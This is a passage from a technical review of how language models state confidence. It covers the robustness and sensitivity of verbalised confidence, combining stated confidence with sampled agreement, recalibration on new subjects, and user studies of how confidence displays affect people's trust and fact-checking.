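A robustness of 0.904 means that confidence in the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.10 across seven versions of the request. The versions used different numerical scales, asked for a "probability", "confidence" or "certainty", or offered a list of phrases. GPT-4o was fairly steady, at 0.945, but the smallest OLMo model scored 0.751, barely better than random numbers would. Switching to phrases generally shifted confidence more than changing the scale or the key word.

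The ranking on robustness is less clear than the table suggests. Xia and colleagues tested the robustness of verbalised confidence by rewording the request for a confidence, but tested the other measures by rewording the request for an answer. When they tested verbalised confidence by rewording the request for an answer too, its robustness was 0.968, higher than that of raw token probability or P(True).

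The low sensitivity is a more serious weakness. On average, stated confidences distinguished different answers less than random numbers did, although those of GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B did better. High stability means little if a model gives nearly every answer the same number. Sensitivity also doesn't measure whether the correct answer gets the higher confidence. For example, GPT-4o gave 0.90 to the correct answer, "ovary", and 0.95 to "Fallopian", and the difference raised its sensitivity score. Sensitivity therefore needs to be reported alongside AUROC.

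For a ladder of claims, the tester should ask about every level in each wording and count how often the order of the confidences changes. If rewording alone moves a confidence by 0.10, a gap of 0.05 between the day and the year may come from the prompt. The format can also determine whether a model gives a confidence at all. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), models rated code they had written, and in 331 cases a model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a confidence category in the other format.

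Xia and colleagues did not test sampled agreement, because their measures already compare several answers.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

Five ratings at each of four levels take 20 requests, so competing methods should be allowed a similar amount of computation. Tokens are a better measure of this than requests, since a new answer with long reasoning can use far more tokens than a one-number rating. A direct question about the whole answer uses few enough tokens to be repeated. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that combining repeated confidence ratings worked better than using a single one in most settings. However, when a model is usually right, a few inconsistent replies can make the combined figure too low.

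Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence and sampled agreement on 17 tasks, using three open models that reason at length. They averaged the stated confidences over the replies that gave the most common answer. They also tested the mean of this average and the agreement. The AUROCs were:

| Questions | Stated, 1 reply | Stated, 8 replies | Agreement, 2 replies | Agreement, 8 replies | Both, 2 replies |
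|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Combining the two measures over two replies beat using either one over eight. A multi-level estimate that needs more than two replies is therefore worth adopting for discrimination only if it beats this combination. The study did not measure calibration, so the combined score would still need recalibrating.

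With eight replies, stated confidence scored slightly higher on average than agreement among them, but on law it scored lower (0.594 against 0.668). Xiong and colleagues had found that agreement worked much better than stated confidence on GPT-3.5. Longer reasoning may be one reason for the difference, since in a test on gpt-oss-20b, agreement was much weaker when the model reasoned at length than when it answered briefly.

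### Moving to a new subject

A correction that works on one subject can be badly wrong on another. In Shen's tests, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on science and 8.94 on misconceptions. A stated confidence of 95% therefore stays at about 95% on science but becomes 58% on misconceptions.

Fixing the calibration may not take many new labels. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a separate model that estimates the confidence of language models whose internals are hidden. On subjects absent from its training, the estimator's ECE was 0.271. Platt scaling fitted to about 100 labelled questions from the new subject cut that to 0.050, but did not restore the discrimination the estimator had lost on the new subject. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that even 50 labelled examples helped substantially with token-based confidence in mathematics.

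These differences between subjects affect how an interface should present stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against presenting high stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the task and setting.

### Showing people one number or several

Finer detail can change how people check an answer without helping them decide. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. The participants had used language models before and did not work in medicine. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong, and could open links or search the web before deciding.

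The researchers assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The first showed no uncertainty, and the second showed a single number for the whole response. The third showed a diagram of the main claim with arguments for and against it, each with its own number. The fourth shaded individual words by token probability. The numbers in the second and third displays came from verbalised confidence, and the researchers adjusted those in the diagram.

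| | No uncertainty | Whole response | Diagram | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Shading words significantly increased agreement with the AI. Showing a single number or a diagram significantly lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays had a significant effect on accuracy.

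The diagram also reduced checking. Compared with no uncertainty display, link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question, and searches fell from 0.34 to 0.25. The paper describes these figures as shares of questions, but they are probably averages, because one of the intervals for link clicks exceeds 100%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside sources.

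The displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the amount of detail may not explain all the effects. The confidences were also uncalibrated. The researchers reviewed the displays to remove obvious conflicts between levels, so the study can't show how people would react to seeing a higher confidence for a day than for the year containing it.

Even so, the results support showing one number by default. Separate numbers for the parts make sense when they point to something the user can check, such as a doubtful date with a source beside it. A designer should measure whether people open the source, because the extra numbers may discourage them from checking it.

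### What people think the number means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and found that they interpreted a confidence percentage in different ways. Some took it as the chance that the response was correct, and others as the share of the response that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

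These readings can imply very different numbers. If an answer makes five independent claims at 0.9 each, "90% confident" would mislead anyone who read it as applying to the whole answer. It would be clearer to show, "Each statement has about a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is about 59%." For a ladder, each number should appear beside its own claim, such as "born in 1879 (95%)" and "on 14 March (60%)".

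Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 adults in the United States. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, sources, sources with confident or cautious wording, or nothing extra.

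Across the confidence displays, people rated answers marked high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those marked low confidence only slightly lower, at 3.62. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression, while correctness had a very large one.

High confidence may still reduce trust more than low confidence when the answer is wrong. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence, although the larger fall may partly reflect a higher starting point. Nobody in the experiment had to act on an answer, and each person saw only one, so the experiment can't show whether people learn to use confidence numbers over time.

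The experiment suggests that accuracy matters more than format when choosing between showing one confidence number and several, but it did not test a display with several. General warnings are no easy substitute for these numbers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 people in which information about the risks of language models lowered trust but did not make people more confident about when to rely on the models.

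Calibration alone may not improve decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.
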